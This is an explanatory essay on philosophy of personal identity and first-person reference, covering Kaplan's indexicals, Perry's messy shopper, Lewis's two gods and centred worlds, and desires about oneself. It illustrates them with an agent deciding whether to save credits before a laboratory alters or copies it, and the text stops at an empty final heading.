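# How an Agent Refers to Its Own Future Self: Indexicals, Personal Identity and Selfish Goals

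## What it means to have one's own future as a goal

An agent has its own future as a goal when it wants things to go well later for the same individual who wants this now. People have this goal when they save money or book a dental appointment. Philosophers have found several separate problems in this ordinary attitude, and mostly different specialists work on them. Philosophers of language study how words such as "I" and "now" refer to a particular person or time. Metaphysicians ask what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one, and moral philosophers ask why anyone should care especially about themselves.

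The problems arise together in a simple example. An agent, human or machine, has 100 credits and saves them to enjoy tomorrow instead of spending them tonight. It then learns that a laboratory may work on it overnight. The laboratory may alter it, so that whoever wakes has different memories, tastes or plans, or may copy it, so that two agents wake. Should the agent still save the credits?

An agent deciding whether to give up a pleasure tonight for a later one of its own has three questions to settle. The question of reference is how it refers to itself as it is now, since it plans to benefit itself and not just anyone. The question of persistence is which being tomorrow, if any, counts as itself. The question of concern is how much that being's welfare weighs against a pleasure tonight or the welfare of others. On most nights nobody has reason to separate these questions, because the same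 body goes to bed and gets up, and the agent assumes that the later pleasure will be its own and worth waiting for.

### Goals and the beneficiaries of goals

Here, a goal is a ranking of outcomes. Suppose the agent could spend the credits on a concert for itself tomorrow, a dinner for itself tonight, or a concert for a stranger tomorrow. A selfish saver ranks its own concert first, the dinner second and the stranger's concert last. An individual is a beneficiary of a goal if making an outcome better for that individual, with everything else unchanged, moves the outcome up the ranking. A goal may have one beneficiary, many, or none, as when somebody wants a certain mountain to stay unclimbed.

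An agent can have a goal without being the one who benefits from it. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, separates the subject of a desire (whose desire it is) from its object (what it is a desire for). Suppose someone wants to help a stranger across the street and succeeds. Moran rejects the egoist's inference that the helper, having got what they wanted, was serving their own interest, because whose desire it was does not determine what it was for. Part of the confusion comes from the word "satisfaction", which can mean either that the object of a desire has come about, whatever anyone feels, or that a person feels satisfied. People sometimes win the fame they wanted and find it empty. An agent that saves 100 credits for its neighbour therefore acts on its own goal just as much as one that saves them for itself, but only the second agent has its own future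 as a goal.

Moran also takes up an argument from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. Egoists tend to assume that a person's happiness consists in getting what they want. If so, someone who wanted only their own happiness would have nothing for it to consist in, except perhaps avoiding pain. To be happy, a person must already want particular things, such as food, music or company. The same is true of the agent with the credits. The goal "Let tomorrow go well for me" gives it something to save for only because it likes concerts. If the laboratory removes that liking overnight, a concert ticket may do no good to whoever wakes up.

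An agent can also act in a way that benefits itself without representing itself as the beneficiary. Moran borrows the case of a squirrel that sees walnuts on a neighbouring branch, wants them and jumps. We can explain the jump by supposing only that the squirrel represents the tree and the nuts, with no further thought about the squirrel that will get fed. Saving for tomorrow's concert is harder to explain this way, because the concert doesn't attract the agent as walnuts in plain view attract the squirrel. Once there are two possible wakers, the agent also needs some way of thinking about whom the credits are for. The theory of reference must address whether a name or a description could do that, or only a thought with the first-person character of "I".

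### Two kinds of sameness

The question "Will it be the same agent tomorrow?" is ambiguous because "same" can mean qualitatively identical or numerically identical. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference in *The Unimportance of Identity* with two white billiard balls. If they are exactly similar, they are qualitatively identical, but they are not numerically identical because there are two of them. If one is painted red, it is no longer qualitatively identical with its earlier self, but it is still numerically the same ball. Qualitative identity also comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity, two poodles very likely have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane.

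Everyday talk conflates numerical and qualitative identity. When people say that a woman is "no longer the same person" since her accident, they mean that her character has changed, which presupposes that she is still numerically the same woman. Parfit observes that he might expect to be a different person after his marriage without expecting to die.

Of the laboratory's two procedures, alteration reduces qualitative sameness, perhaps drastically, and leaves open whether the agent who wakes is numerically the one who saved the credits. The other procedure makes an exact copy, which is qualitatively the same as the agent. But the two white balls are also qualitatively the same without being the same ball, so similarity alone cannot make the copy the agent. The problem is harder when there are two equally good copies.

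### Stages and what joins them

The agent as it is tonight, considered apart from whatever it will be tomorrow, is a "stage" of the agent. The American philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, describes a person-stage as a physical object that does many of the things a person does. It walks, talks and thinks, and it has beliefs and desires, but it begins abruptly and soon ends, so it cannot do anything that takes a long time. Tonight's stage can decide to save, but it cannot save and then go to the concert, because it will have ended by the time the concert starts. Doing both requires something that lasts, or at least a later stage that stands in the right relation to the earlier one.

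Not just any relation between stages makes them stages of one person. In *Sticking Stages Together*, Hawley gives the example of combining the reader's weekend stages with her own weekday stages, a collection that nobody thinks makes up a person. She also notes that she goes to the supermarket today so that certain future stages will not go hungry, but makes no provision for the vast majority of future stages, so something must distinguish the stages she shops for from the rest.

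As Lewis acknowledges, some philosophers deny that person-stages exist. They hold that the whole person is present at each moment, and that identity is the only relation that joins today's person to tomorrow's. They can read "tonight's stage" as shorthand for "the agent as it is tonight", and the puzzle about the credits remains.

### Criteria and evidence

A persistence criterion is a rule about what makes a later being the same individual as an earlier one. Parfit defines the criterion of personal identity as the relation that makes a person at one time and a person at another one and the same person. This criterion differs from the evidence used to identify someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* uses fingerprints as an example. A court may rightly conclude from matching prints that the accused is the criminal, but having those prints is not what makes the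 accused the same person as the criminal. A person could survive without fingers, and someone else could have identical prints.

Suppose that the bank will release the 100 credits tomorrow to whoever gives the passphrase that the agent chose tonight. Normally, knowing the passphrase is excellent evidence that the claimant is that agent. But an altered agent might have forgotten it and still be the same agent, and if there were two copies of the agent, both would know it. The bank needs a rule for paying out, but the agent wants to know whether it will be there to collect, and refining the bank's procedure would not answer that question.

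Evidence can also conflict. In a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, cited in the encyclopedia, somebody replaces Charlie's memories with accurate apparent memories of the life of Guy Fawkes. The memories suggest that Fawkes has come back, but the body suggests that this is still Charlie. Deciding which evidence to trust seems to require some view of what persistence is, which may be why the two questions were so easily confused. According to the encyclopedia, the question of evidence dominated English-language work on personal identity from the 1950s to the 1970s.

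Asking which *person* tomorrow is the agent makes the substantive assumption that the agent must still be a person, or still be an agent, in order to exist at all. A persistence criterion ought to settle whether a human being could survive in an irreversible vegetative state, with no mental life left, and the encyclopedia warns against settling this through the phrasing of the question. The laboratory might likewise leave behind something that can neither plan nor enjoy anything. That thing could still be the agent who saved, though the credits would then be of no use to it.

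### One's own good, and staying in existence as a means

Two agents each save 100 credits. One is a music lover who wants to go to a concert. The other is cataloguing a library's manuscripts, cares only about the finished catalogue, and is saving for repairs it needs to keep working. Both provide for their own future, but only the music lover does so for its own benefit. The cataloguer would not prefer a future that was better for itself if the catalogue stayed the same.

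The music lover's self-concern is *final*, because it wants its own good for its own sake. The cataloguer's is *instrumental*, because it wants to stay in existence as a means to something else. Setiya (2015), in *Selfish Reasons*, draws the same distinction between reasons. Harm to me might prevent me from meeting my obligations, and benefit to me might add to the general happiness, but these facts do not supply reasons of self-concern, "whose normative explanation stops with my well-being". Offering each agent a replacement shows the difference. If another worker would finish the catalogue equally well, the cataloguer loses nothing it cares about by handing over the credits and ceasing to exist. If an equally appreciative stranger takes the music lover's seat, the music lover loses what it was saving for.

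The distinction matters when interpreting behaviour, because an agent may protect its own existence for the sake of almost any long project. This point recurs in formal models of artificial agents. Having one's own good as a final goal also does not entail wanting to exist no matter what. If tomorrow held nothing but pain, the music lover might have a self-interested reason to prefer not to wake, but the cataloguer would still have a reason to wake and continue the work.

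### Why an answer to one question does not supply the others

*Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) quotes Parfit's formulation of one theory of rationality, which gives each person the aim "that [my] life go, for [me], as well as possible". This aim has a definite meaning only if it is settled who "my" refers to, when that life begins and ends, and how to weigh its parts against each other.

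The agent still knows who is reading the laboratory's notice. Parfit imagines facing an operation that will remodel his brain and body, and asking of the person who will wake, "Will that person be me?" He knows who is asking, but knowing this does not help him answer. Reference is harder if he is about to split. On Lewis's view, two lasting people already share the stage that thinks "let me survive" before the split, so unless "me" refers to that stage, it fails to pick out either of them. Before a split, then, one can refer securely to the present stage but not to a lasting individual. But this difficulty comes from the facts about persistence, which the word "me" does not determine.

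An agent's belief about whether it will persist does not determine how much it cares about whoever wakes up tomorrow. Suppose two agents both expect to be altered before waking. The first is certain that the altered waker will be itself, but it cares little about tomorrow and spends everything on dinner. The second is certain that the waker will be somebody else, yet it saves all 100 credits because it cares about whoever will carry on its friendships, and the waker will do so. An onlooker who assumed that agents save only for themselves would be wrong about whether each agent expects to persist.

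Many people will feel that the second agent is just being generous. It is natural to think that I am justified in special concern for a future person "only if he will be me", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* puts it. The encyclopedia's entry on personal identity tests this thought with a case much like the credits. Surgeons are going to put your brain into my head, and the resulting person will suffer terribly unless one of us pays a large sum beforehand. If we are both entirely selfish, who has reason to pay? One answer is whichever of us will be the sufferer. Another is that selfish concern properly follows some other relation, which usually goes along with identity but doesn't have to.

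Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, takes the opposite view. He considers someone who will divide overnight into two people, Lefty and Righty, and holds that both deserve the original's prudential concern (the concern one has for one's own future) although neither is the original. He takes this position from Parfit, does little to defend it himself, and notes that Lewis, among others, rejects it. *Will it be me?* (2020) describes a wider range of responses: some philosophers keep looking for an account of identity that would justify egocentric concern, others allow such concern to hold between distinct people, and still others think we should give it up. The paper also questions the sharp line that all of them draw between facts about identity and our feelings about those facts. Still, the disagreement shows that "that will be me, so I should care" leaves out a premise, which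 is what the parties dispute.

The premise that only its own future matters to an agent doesn't settle how much each part of that future matters. The agent might still give tomorrow full weight and next year half. How much an agent cares may also differ from how much it ought to care, and Weber says explicitly that he means the latter. Nor does concern establish identity, since a parent may care more about the pain of a child, who is someone else, than about their own.

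The fact that "I" refers to me is not enough to give me a reason for special concern about myself. In *Self Matters*, Guillot and O'Brien (2023) describe a drug trial in which one of ten participants received the active tablet and the rest a placebo. The scientists then discover that the drug carries a very high risk of paralysis. As a participant, I feel sorry for whoever took the active tablet, but my reaction is of a different kind when I learn that it was me. Setiya accepts that people react this way, but denies that the first-person character of the thought gives them a reason to. He asks why I should care so much about a person merely because I know her beliefs first-hand. In his view, self-love is permissible on the same grounds as love for any other human being. Guillot and O'Brien answer that I also relate to myself as the one who acts, and that this relation does supply a reason.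 They may be right, but their answer depends on a substantial argument about agency.

The encyclopedia calls the various problems of personal identity "largely independent", which leaves room for some connection between them, and Register, in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, argues that the connection is substantial. Register proposes that the way we think about the self partly determines what the self is. If so, the agent's conception of itself tonight could affect what it is able to survive, and we could not settle the question of persistence without examining self-representation. But because the way we think about the self only partly determines what it is, it does not follow that the agent could survive whatever the laboratory does simply by taking a broad view of what counts as itself.

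## What the word "I" adds to any description of oneself

Suppose the laboratory puts up a notice that the occupant of Room 12 will be altered overnight. The agent with the 100 credits is in Room 12 but doesn't know its room number. It can understand the notice, feel sorry for the occupant of Room 12 and go on looking forward to its own concert. It starts to wonder about its savings only when it has a thought it would express as "I am the occupant of Room 12". Philosophers largely agree about what the word "I" does in that sentence, but they disagree about whether the thought behind it belongs to a special kind or whether the agent had simply failed to connect two ways of thinking of one individual, as people often do.

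### The rule for "I" and what the rule delivers

"I", like "now", "here" and "yesterday", is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, when or where. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001), many philosophers follow David Kaplan in giving such words two sorts of meaning. The *content* of a sentence is what somebody says by uttering it on a particular occasion. Its *character* is the rule, the same on every occasion, that determines the content from the occasion. Kaplan, in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, gives the example "I was insulted yesterday". When he says this on 21 April 1973, the content is roughly that David Kaplan is insulted on 20 April 1973. If you say it, or he says it again a week later, the character is the same but the content is different, even if every utterance is true.

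We can write the rule as a function. Let a context *c* consist of an agent, a time, a place and the surrounding circumstances. A character takes each context to a content, and for the commonest indexicals the American philosopher John Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, summarises Kaplan's rules as follows:

- the character of "I" takes *c* to the agent of *c*;
- the character of "now" takes *c* to the time of *c*;
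- the character of "here" takes *c* to the place of *c*.

The word "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but it contributes only that person, and not the description "whoever is saying this", to what is said. When someone truly says "I might have kept quiet", they are describing a possible situation in which that same person exists but nobody is speaking. If "I" were short for "whoever is saying this", it would pick out no one in that situation.

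"I" also refers to the speaker without the help of a pointing gesture. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, contrasts it with words such as "he" and "that", which normally need a gesture and can fail to refer when the gesture fails. For example, a speaker might say "he" while pointing at a flower that he mistakes for a man in disguise. A speaker who says "I" refers to himself even if he points at somebody else or believes that he is somebody else. If a patient with the delusion of being Napoleon says "I am cold", he is saying that he himself is cold, not that Napoleon is. Kaplan's claim is about the meaning of the English word, and he allows that a speaker might use the same sound as a nickname for Irving.

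Suppose an agent is named Robin. By Kaplan's rules, "I will undergo alteration", as Robin says it, has the same content as "Robin will undergo alteration". If believing something is just standing in a relation to a content, then a Robin who has forgotten its name and reads that Robin will undergo alteration already believes what it would express by saying "I will undergo alteration". Yet it doesn't worry about being altered. On this theory, "I" contributes no more to the content of what Robin says about itself than the name does, but the belief Robin would express with "I" makes a great difference to what Robin does.

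### The messy shopper

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart down one side of a tall counter and back up the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit, but he never caught up with anyone. Finally he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to rearrange it.

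Perry argues from this story that something is wrong with the traditional picture of belief. We can set the argument out in four steps:

1. The shopper stopped because he acquired a belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess".
2. Let D be any name or description of the shopper that contains no indexical. He could believe that D is making a mess and still carry on the chase, provided he did not believe that he himself was D.
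3. To repair the explanation we have to add that he believed "I am D", and this brings "I" back in.
4. So no belief that we can state without an indexical explains, by itself, why he stopped.

Perry argues that the claim about D holds even when D is the shopper's own name. "He came to believe that John Perry was making a mess" sounds like an explanation because we assume that people know their own names and, without noticing, we supply the missing belief that he is John Perry. If the shopper had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as effectively.

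Even a description that the thinker has in mind on a particular occasion can't replace "I" in his belief. A defender of the traditional picture might propose such a replacement while conceding that no single description replaces "I" in general. Perry imagines that he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. The belief that this philosopher is making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believes "I am that philosopher", which contains the indexical again. The description might also not fit him, because he has forgotten that he shaved that morning and went to a different supermarket. In that case the belief containing the description is false, even though the belief he acquired, that he was making a mess, is true.

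Dropping the requirement for a description doesn't solve the problem, because Perry can have a true belief about himself without realizing it is about him. Suppose there are mirrors at either end of the counter. Perry sees himself in one, mistakes his reflection for the culprit on the far side, and says "He is making a mess". His belief is true and is about John Perry, but he speeds up to catch the culprit instead of stopping.

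Another proposal makes the indexical part of what is believed. On this view, "I am making a mess" expresses a proposition that is true for some people at some times and false for others, just as "Elizabeth is Queen" was true in 1960 and false in 1940. But any other shopper who has seen the torn sack also believes that this proposition is true for Perry, and that shopper has no reason to search his own cart. Requiring the believer to be the person he believes it is true for doesn't solve the problem. Perry meets that requirement when he looks in a mirror and, without recognizing himself, believes the proposition is true for the man he sees. He still has to believe that he is that man, and we still have no account of that belief.

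Perry's solution is to separate *what* a person believes from the *belief state* in which they believe it. Well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, which leads each of them to look in their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. The distinction follows Kaplan's between character, which corresponds to the belief state, and content, which corresponds to what is believed. A person can also keep one belief while moving through several states. A professor who has known all week that the department meeting is at noon sits in his office until he thinks "It starts now", and then he gets up. What he believes about noon stays the same, but as the hour approaches and passes, his state changes, making preparation, movement and finally apology appropriate. Someone who loses track of the change of context, like Rip Van Winkle waking after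 twenty years, keeps his old states and ends up with a whole set of false beliefs.

On this account, anyone in the building can believe of the occupant of Room 12 that it will undergo alteration. Anyone can also be in the state that goes with "I will undergo alteration", including someone down the hall who has misread the notice. But only the occupant can believe this about the occupant by being in that state.

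Perry considers an alternative, which he attributes to the German logician Gottlob Frege, that "I am making a mess" expresses a private proposition that only the speaker can grasp. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against this view. He rejects it because he believes in one common world and doesn't think the supermarket example gives him a reason to add private ones.

The argument is weaker in realistic settings because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) notes, most people can describe themselves uniquely if they try hard enough. An opponent can therefore reply that the shopper only lacked some ordinary information about the person who met his description. Anyone who insists that he instead lacked the belief "I am that person" is assuming the theory in dispute. According to the entry, advocates do better with cases in which two people share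 all the relevant information but act differently. In one of Perry's examples, a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls into a ball and his companion runs for help. This example doesn't require anyone to be confused about who they are.

### "He himself" and the two gods

Perry credits many of his points to the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who had been publishing on the problem since 1966. Castañeda studied how we report other people's thoughts about themselves. One of his examples, which Lewis repeats in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), is "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire". On the natural reading, "he" means "he himself", and Castañeda argues that we cannot replace it with any other expression.

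Suppose the owners of *Soul* appointed a new editor this morning and have not told him yet. If he has read that the magazine's new editor is a millionaire but still thinks he is poor, he knows that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire without knowing that he himself is one. If he has instead seen his own bank statement but never heard of the magazine, he knows that he himself is a millionaire without knowing anything about its editor. So neither report implies the other. The phrase "he himself" lets an onlooker report in the third person what the thinker would express with "I". An onlooker can therefore say that the agent in Room 12 has failed to grasp that it itself will be altered.

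Lewis uses a purer case of ignorance to argue that propositions, the standard objects of belief, are the wrong kind of object. He takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. Someone who learns that a certain glue dissolves in acetone rules out every world in which it doesn't. A person who had ruled out every world except the actual one would know every true proposition.

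Lewis imagines two gods who know which world they inhabit, and so know every proposition that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know all this, but neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis concludes that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions.

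Lewis suggests that the gods might be in this predicament because they see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell from which point they see it. Readers may still doubt that this is possible, since a god who throws thunderbolts would presumably feel himself doing it. They can consider Perry's amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building, which help him work out what sort of world he lives in but not who or where he is. He could work that out if he learned that exactly one person in the world is in a certain perceptual situation and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on floor six. But he would be relying on his knowledge that he himself is in that situation, which is not knowledge of a proposition in Lewis's sense.

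Lewis proposes that believing something always means ascribing a property to oneself. The god on the tallest mountain would come to ascribe to himself the property of living there, which his neighbour lacks. Ordinary beliefs about the world work the same way. A man who believes that the glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. If one person in a world has this property, everyone there does, so ascribing it to himself doesn't help him find his place within the world. Lewis calls the self-ascription of properties belief *de se*, about oneself as oneself, and treats belief in propositions as a special case.

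### Possible worlds with a marked individual

We can also represent these beliefs with *centred worlds*, which is equivalent to Lewis's method and often more convenient. A centred world is a complete way things could be, with one individual and one time in it marked. We write it as ⟨w, t, i⟩, for world, time and individual. Every property F corresponds to the set of all triples in which *i* has F at *t* in *w*. The two gods have ruled out all worlds but one, but each is left with two centred worlds, one marking the god with the manna and the other marking the god with the thunderbolts.

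The notice about Room 12 gives a slightly richer example. Suppose the agent knows at first only that it is in Room 12 or Room 14, that somebody else is in the other room, and that the laboratory will alter exactly one of the two occupants. With the time fixed as tonight, it has four possibilities to consider:

| | The agent is in Room 12 | The agent is in Room 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory alters the occupant of Room 12 | The agent is altered | The agent is spared |
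| The laboratory alters the occupant of Room 14 | The agent is spared | The agent is altered |

Each row is an ordinary possible world, and each cell is a centred world. Reading the notice lets the agent rule out the bottom row, but leaves it as uncertain about its own fate as before. If it also reads the number on the door, it can rule out the right-hand column and learns that it will be altered. The belief "I will undergo alteration" is true in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and no row or combination of rows contains exactly those two cells. The agent could also acquire this belief without learning which world is actual, if a technician told it "It's you".

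Lewis and Perry give different accounts of what two believers share. In one of Perry's examples, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man named Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume and thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", as Hume did in 1775. Lewis holds that the two men believe the same thing, since both self-ascribe the property of having written the *Treatise*, but only Hume has the property. Perry holds that they are in the same belief state, but that this state gives them different beliefs, one about Hume and the other about Heimson. Both theories group Heimson with Hume for predicting behaviour, so the choice between them makes little difference for an agent deciding what to save.

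The triples neatly represent the subject's place in a theory of belief, but they don't explain how a thinker ascribes a property to itself. Holton (2005) points out that Lewis makes two separate moves. He replaces propositions with properties, and he takes self-ascription as the basic relation between a believer and what they believe. The occupant of Room 14 can also consider the property of being about to undergo alteration and ascribe it to the neighbour. The property becomes part of a belief about oneself only when somebody ascribes it to *themselves*, and the set of centred worlds is the same whoever they ascribe it to. In the abstract of *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation* (1983), Lewis holds that the subject cannot be identified by acquaintance or by description, and again takes the alternatives to be possible individuals situated in worlds.

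### How a thought can be about oneself without a description

Perry's account of the mechanism starts from what he calls a *self-notion*. *For Their Eyes Only* (Calado Barbosa and Perini-Santos, 2022) quotes a passage from his later work in which he says that indexicals correspond, in our beliefs, to notions with particular roles in how we find things out and how we act, not to words with a special conventional meaning. A person's self-notion is the one that collects information gained in ways that normally inform people about themselves, and that drives actions that normally affect whoever performs them.

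Feeling hungry is a way of finding out about oneself, and Perry adds that looking outward is too. When he sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer, he learns about the waiter and the mug, but he also learns that he has a beer in front of him. He then lifts the mug and drinks, which refreshes the same person who made the movement. He doesn't need an inner word for himself to get from seeing the beer to drinking it, and other animals don't need one to act on what they see either.

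This model explains the supermarket case. Before his discovery, Perry had two unconnected notions of one man. The first, his notion of the messy shopper, collected information from the trail of sugar and guided his chase. The second, his self-notion, collected what he felt and saw of his own body and cart, and controlled his hands. The information that someone was making a mess was only in the first. When he realised that both notions were of the same man, this information passed to his self-notion, and he reached for the torn sack. The belief that the bearded philosopher in Safeway was making a mess could have had this effect only if that information also passed to his self-notion.

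A self-notion doesn't need a description to pick out the person it is about, because its role determines that. Perry's self-notion is about Perry because it receives information from his senses and directs his body's actions. It would still be about him if he were wrong about his name, his beard and the shop he is in. Like the rule for the word "I", the same design works for any number of people, just as we can all use the same kind of movement to scratch our own backs.

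The word "normally" is needed because someone looking at a mirror or a video screen may get information about himself through a channel that usually carries information about others, or the reverse. A self-notion may therefore contain falsehoods, and a person may mistake someone else's properties for his own. But some thoughts about oneself are not open to this kind of mistake.

Suppose I am in a tangle of bodies after a party game has gone wrong. I see a broken arm and think "I have a broken arm", but the arm belongs to the person underneath me. I am right that somebody has a broken arm and wrong about who it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, uses this case to illustrate an error through misidentification. Now suppose I feel a pain and think "I am in pain". Perhaps I can be wrong about whether the sensation is a pain, but it seems I can't have correctly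 detected somebody's pain and mistaken that person for me. In an influential 1968 paper, the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called judgements like this one *immune to error through misidentification*.

The judgement "I have a broken arm" rests on two beliefs, that the owner of *that* arm has a broken arm and that I am the owner of that arm. "I am in pain" does not rest on two such beliefs. Some thoughts about oneself must not depend on an identification like "I am the owner of that arm", because that identification is itself a thought about oneself and would otherwise need another to support it, and so on without end. François Recanati goes further and holds that the content of a thought like "I am in pain" is simply *being in pain*, with no component standing for the person. On this view, the content cannot identify the wrong person because it does not identify anyone.

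Philosophers dispute how many judgements have this immunity, and some doubt that any do. Even if some do, the immunity would be of limited use to someone saving for the future. Suppose the agent in Room 12 expects to hear tomorrow's concert because it knows that whoever wakes in Room 12 will go. This expectation depends on an identification, because the agent assumes that it will be the one who wakes there. The agent could be right that someone will enjoy the concert but wrong to think that it will be that person.

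### Whether "I" is just another way of thinking of somebody

The sceptics grant that the shopper learned something but deny that his case calls for a special theory. De Ponte reports in *Demystifying the Myth* that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever retell the supermarket story with "Superman" and "Clark Kent" in place of "I" and "John Perry". A person who believes that Clark Kent is in the room may do nothing, although she would rush over if she believed that Superman was. Frege had already pointed out that we can think of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing, and Cappelen and Dever take the shopper's case to be another instance of this. Ofra Magidor similarly concludes that attitudes about oneself don't require changing a general account of belief and desire.

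Their objection seriously weakens the four-step argument on its own. In an example from Morgan's *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (2023), someone wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to send one to Phosphorus, but doesn't send it because he doesn't know that both names refer to Venus. For any description D of the planet, he could believe that he can hit D and still not launch, if he didn't believe that Hesperus was D. To repair the explanation, we would have to mention Hesperus again. So if the argument established a special category of "I"-beliefs, it would also establish one of "Hesperus"-beliefs.

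De Ponte defends Perry with replies from Perry's 2019 book *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*. One is that his critics Cappelen and Dever misstate the phenomenon when they present him as claiming that swapping "I" for another term can turn a true explanation into a false one. If Perry says "John Perry is making a mess" instead of "I am making a mess", the sentence remains true, but its power to explain his behaviour changes. This reply corrects the misreading but doesn't by itself answer the objection, because Perry himself allows that swapping any referring expression for another may change a sentence's explanatory force.

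Perry's other reply is more effective. He distinguishes cases in which people do the same thing in different ways, as when the shopper believes something about one man in two ways, from cases in which people do different things in the same way, as Hume and Heimson do. The story of Superman and Clark Kent matches only the first kind. The example of Hume and Heimson bears directly on what selfish savers have in common, though Cappelen and Dever call it irrelevant. Each saver has a different beneficiary, but they all think of that beneficiary in the same way. The name "Hesperus", by contrast, refers to the same planet whoever uses it.

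In 2022 Perry defended a more modest claim. Jane tells her office-mate Fred that her committee meets at noon, then looks at her watch, says "The meeting starts now" and dashes off. Both sentences refer to the same time, but only the second lets Fred work out why she is leaving at that moment. Perry calls "now" essential, "or at any rate very useful", for conveying this. He denies ever having claimed that Jane needs a mental indexical to have the belief that moves her. His claim is hard to dispute, and even a sceptic can accept it, because it concerns what Jane's words convey to Fred. Calado Barbosa and Perini-Santos further separate what people say from what they think. They doubt that a shopper alone in an aisle is disposed to say "I am making a mess" at all, unless he is saving face in front of possible witnesses.

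In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan accepts that thoughts about oneself are essential to action but denies that they are indexical. To understand an indexical, an interpreter must find its referent from the context. If an undated postcard from Barcelona reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", you need to know independently that Alvin wrote it. Nobody has to do this with their own thoughts, because other people's thoughts never occur in their head. Millikan therefore compares her inner term for herself to a proper name, which she writes "@RM". Unlike other names, it is connected to her abilities, since it stands for the one person whose behaviour she can directly control. She then suspects that she doesn't need even a name. A honeybee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, although no part of the dance stands for either. Millikan's intentions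 may likewise guide her without representing her.

Millikan and Perry disagree less on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. Both explain the shopper's change of behaviour by the role a mental state plays, and neither explanation requires an inner counterpart of the word "I".

### Acting without a thought about oneself

The sceptics also argue that people can act without any thought about themselves. In Magidor's example, which Morgan develops, Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she fishes in her pocket for a banknote. She need not form a further intention about her own hand, just as she need not form one about her shoulder blade. In a similar case from Cappelen and Dever, Herman saves a child, Nora, while thinking only of her. Peter Ludlow objects that Herman's concern for Nora is hard to understand unless he also has some thought about himself, such as that she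 is his daughter.

Morgan sides with the sceptics about "I" but not about "now". Ofra is the one who donates because the intention is hers, and one person's intention cannot result in another person's action. But the time at which someone has an intention doesn't explain when they act. If Morgan does his exercises at 12.03, his having an intention at 12.03 to do them at some time or other doesn't explain why he does them then, because people can hold an intention for hours. An intention to do them at 12.03 doesn't explain it either, unless he realises that it is now 12.03. So action requires thoughts about the present as such, even if it doesn't require thoughts about oneself.

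If Morgan is right, an agent could give its credits to Oxfam without thinking about itself. But these examples work because the intention isn't about the agent. As Morgan observes, if Ofra's desire were that *Ofra* donate, we would again have to ask why it should move her if she doesn't know that she is Ofra. An agent that wants a concert for itself is in Ofra's position, whatever we call the thought that connects the notice about Room 12 with its own savings.

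That thought picks out the agent as it is tonight, leaving aside which thinker "I" refers to if several overlap. Suppose the agent writes a note before going to sleep: "These credits are for you. Spend them on a concert." Whoever wakes and reads it will take "you" to mean themselves, which follows the rule for the word correctly, and if two agents wake, both will do this. The rule identifies the reader on each occasion, but it doesn't determine whether any reader is the agent who wrote the note.

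## Wanting something for oneself

The notice about Room 12 bothers the agent only because the agent wants a concert for itself tomorrow. Wants raise the same puzzle as beliefs, since people can want something for an individual without realising who that individual is. Ninan (2009), in *Persistence and the First-Person Perspective*, describes John, a political candidate, drinking whisky in front of the television. A wise-looking bearded candidate on the screen impresses John so much that John expects the man to win. The bearded man is John, but John is too drunk to notice, and he thinks gloomily that he himself will lose.

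Suppose John has a holiday to give away. What he should do with it depends on which of these he wants:

- "I want the winner to be happy." John should wait for the result and send the holiday to whoever wins.
- "I want that man to be happy." He should post the holiday to the man on the screen, and he will be surprised when it arrives at his own door.
- "I want to be happy." He should keep the holiday.

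If John goes on to win, all three wants turn out to be for the same person to get the holiday, but they lead him to do different things in the meantime. Only "I want to be happy" is a desire *de se*, a desire about himself as himself. His goodwill towards the man on the screen also benefits John, but nobody would call him selfish for sending a holiday to a stranger he admired.

English grammar marks this difference. Ninan observes that "John expects to win" is false of drunken John, although "John expects that he will win" is arguably true. "Wants" seems to work the same way. Even if John wants the bearded man to be happy, it doesn't follow that John wants to be happy.

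Lewis's account of belief carries over to these cases. To want to be happy is to want to have the property of being happy, and we can represent what John wants by the set of centred worlds in which the marked individual is happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which A wants to lead and B wants to follow. Both favour exactly the worlds in which A leads and B follows, so we can distinguish their desires by the properties they want to have, but not by the worlds they favour. If B also wanted to lead, they would want the same property and their desires would conflict.

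"I want that man to be happy" fits less easily into this framework, because the man is not at the centre of the thought. Ninan (2013) remarks in *Self-Location and Other-Location* that philosophers have said less about how centred worlds should represent thoughts about other individuals.

### Two rooms and one ticket

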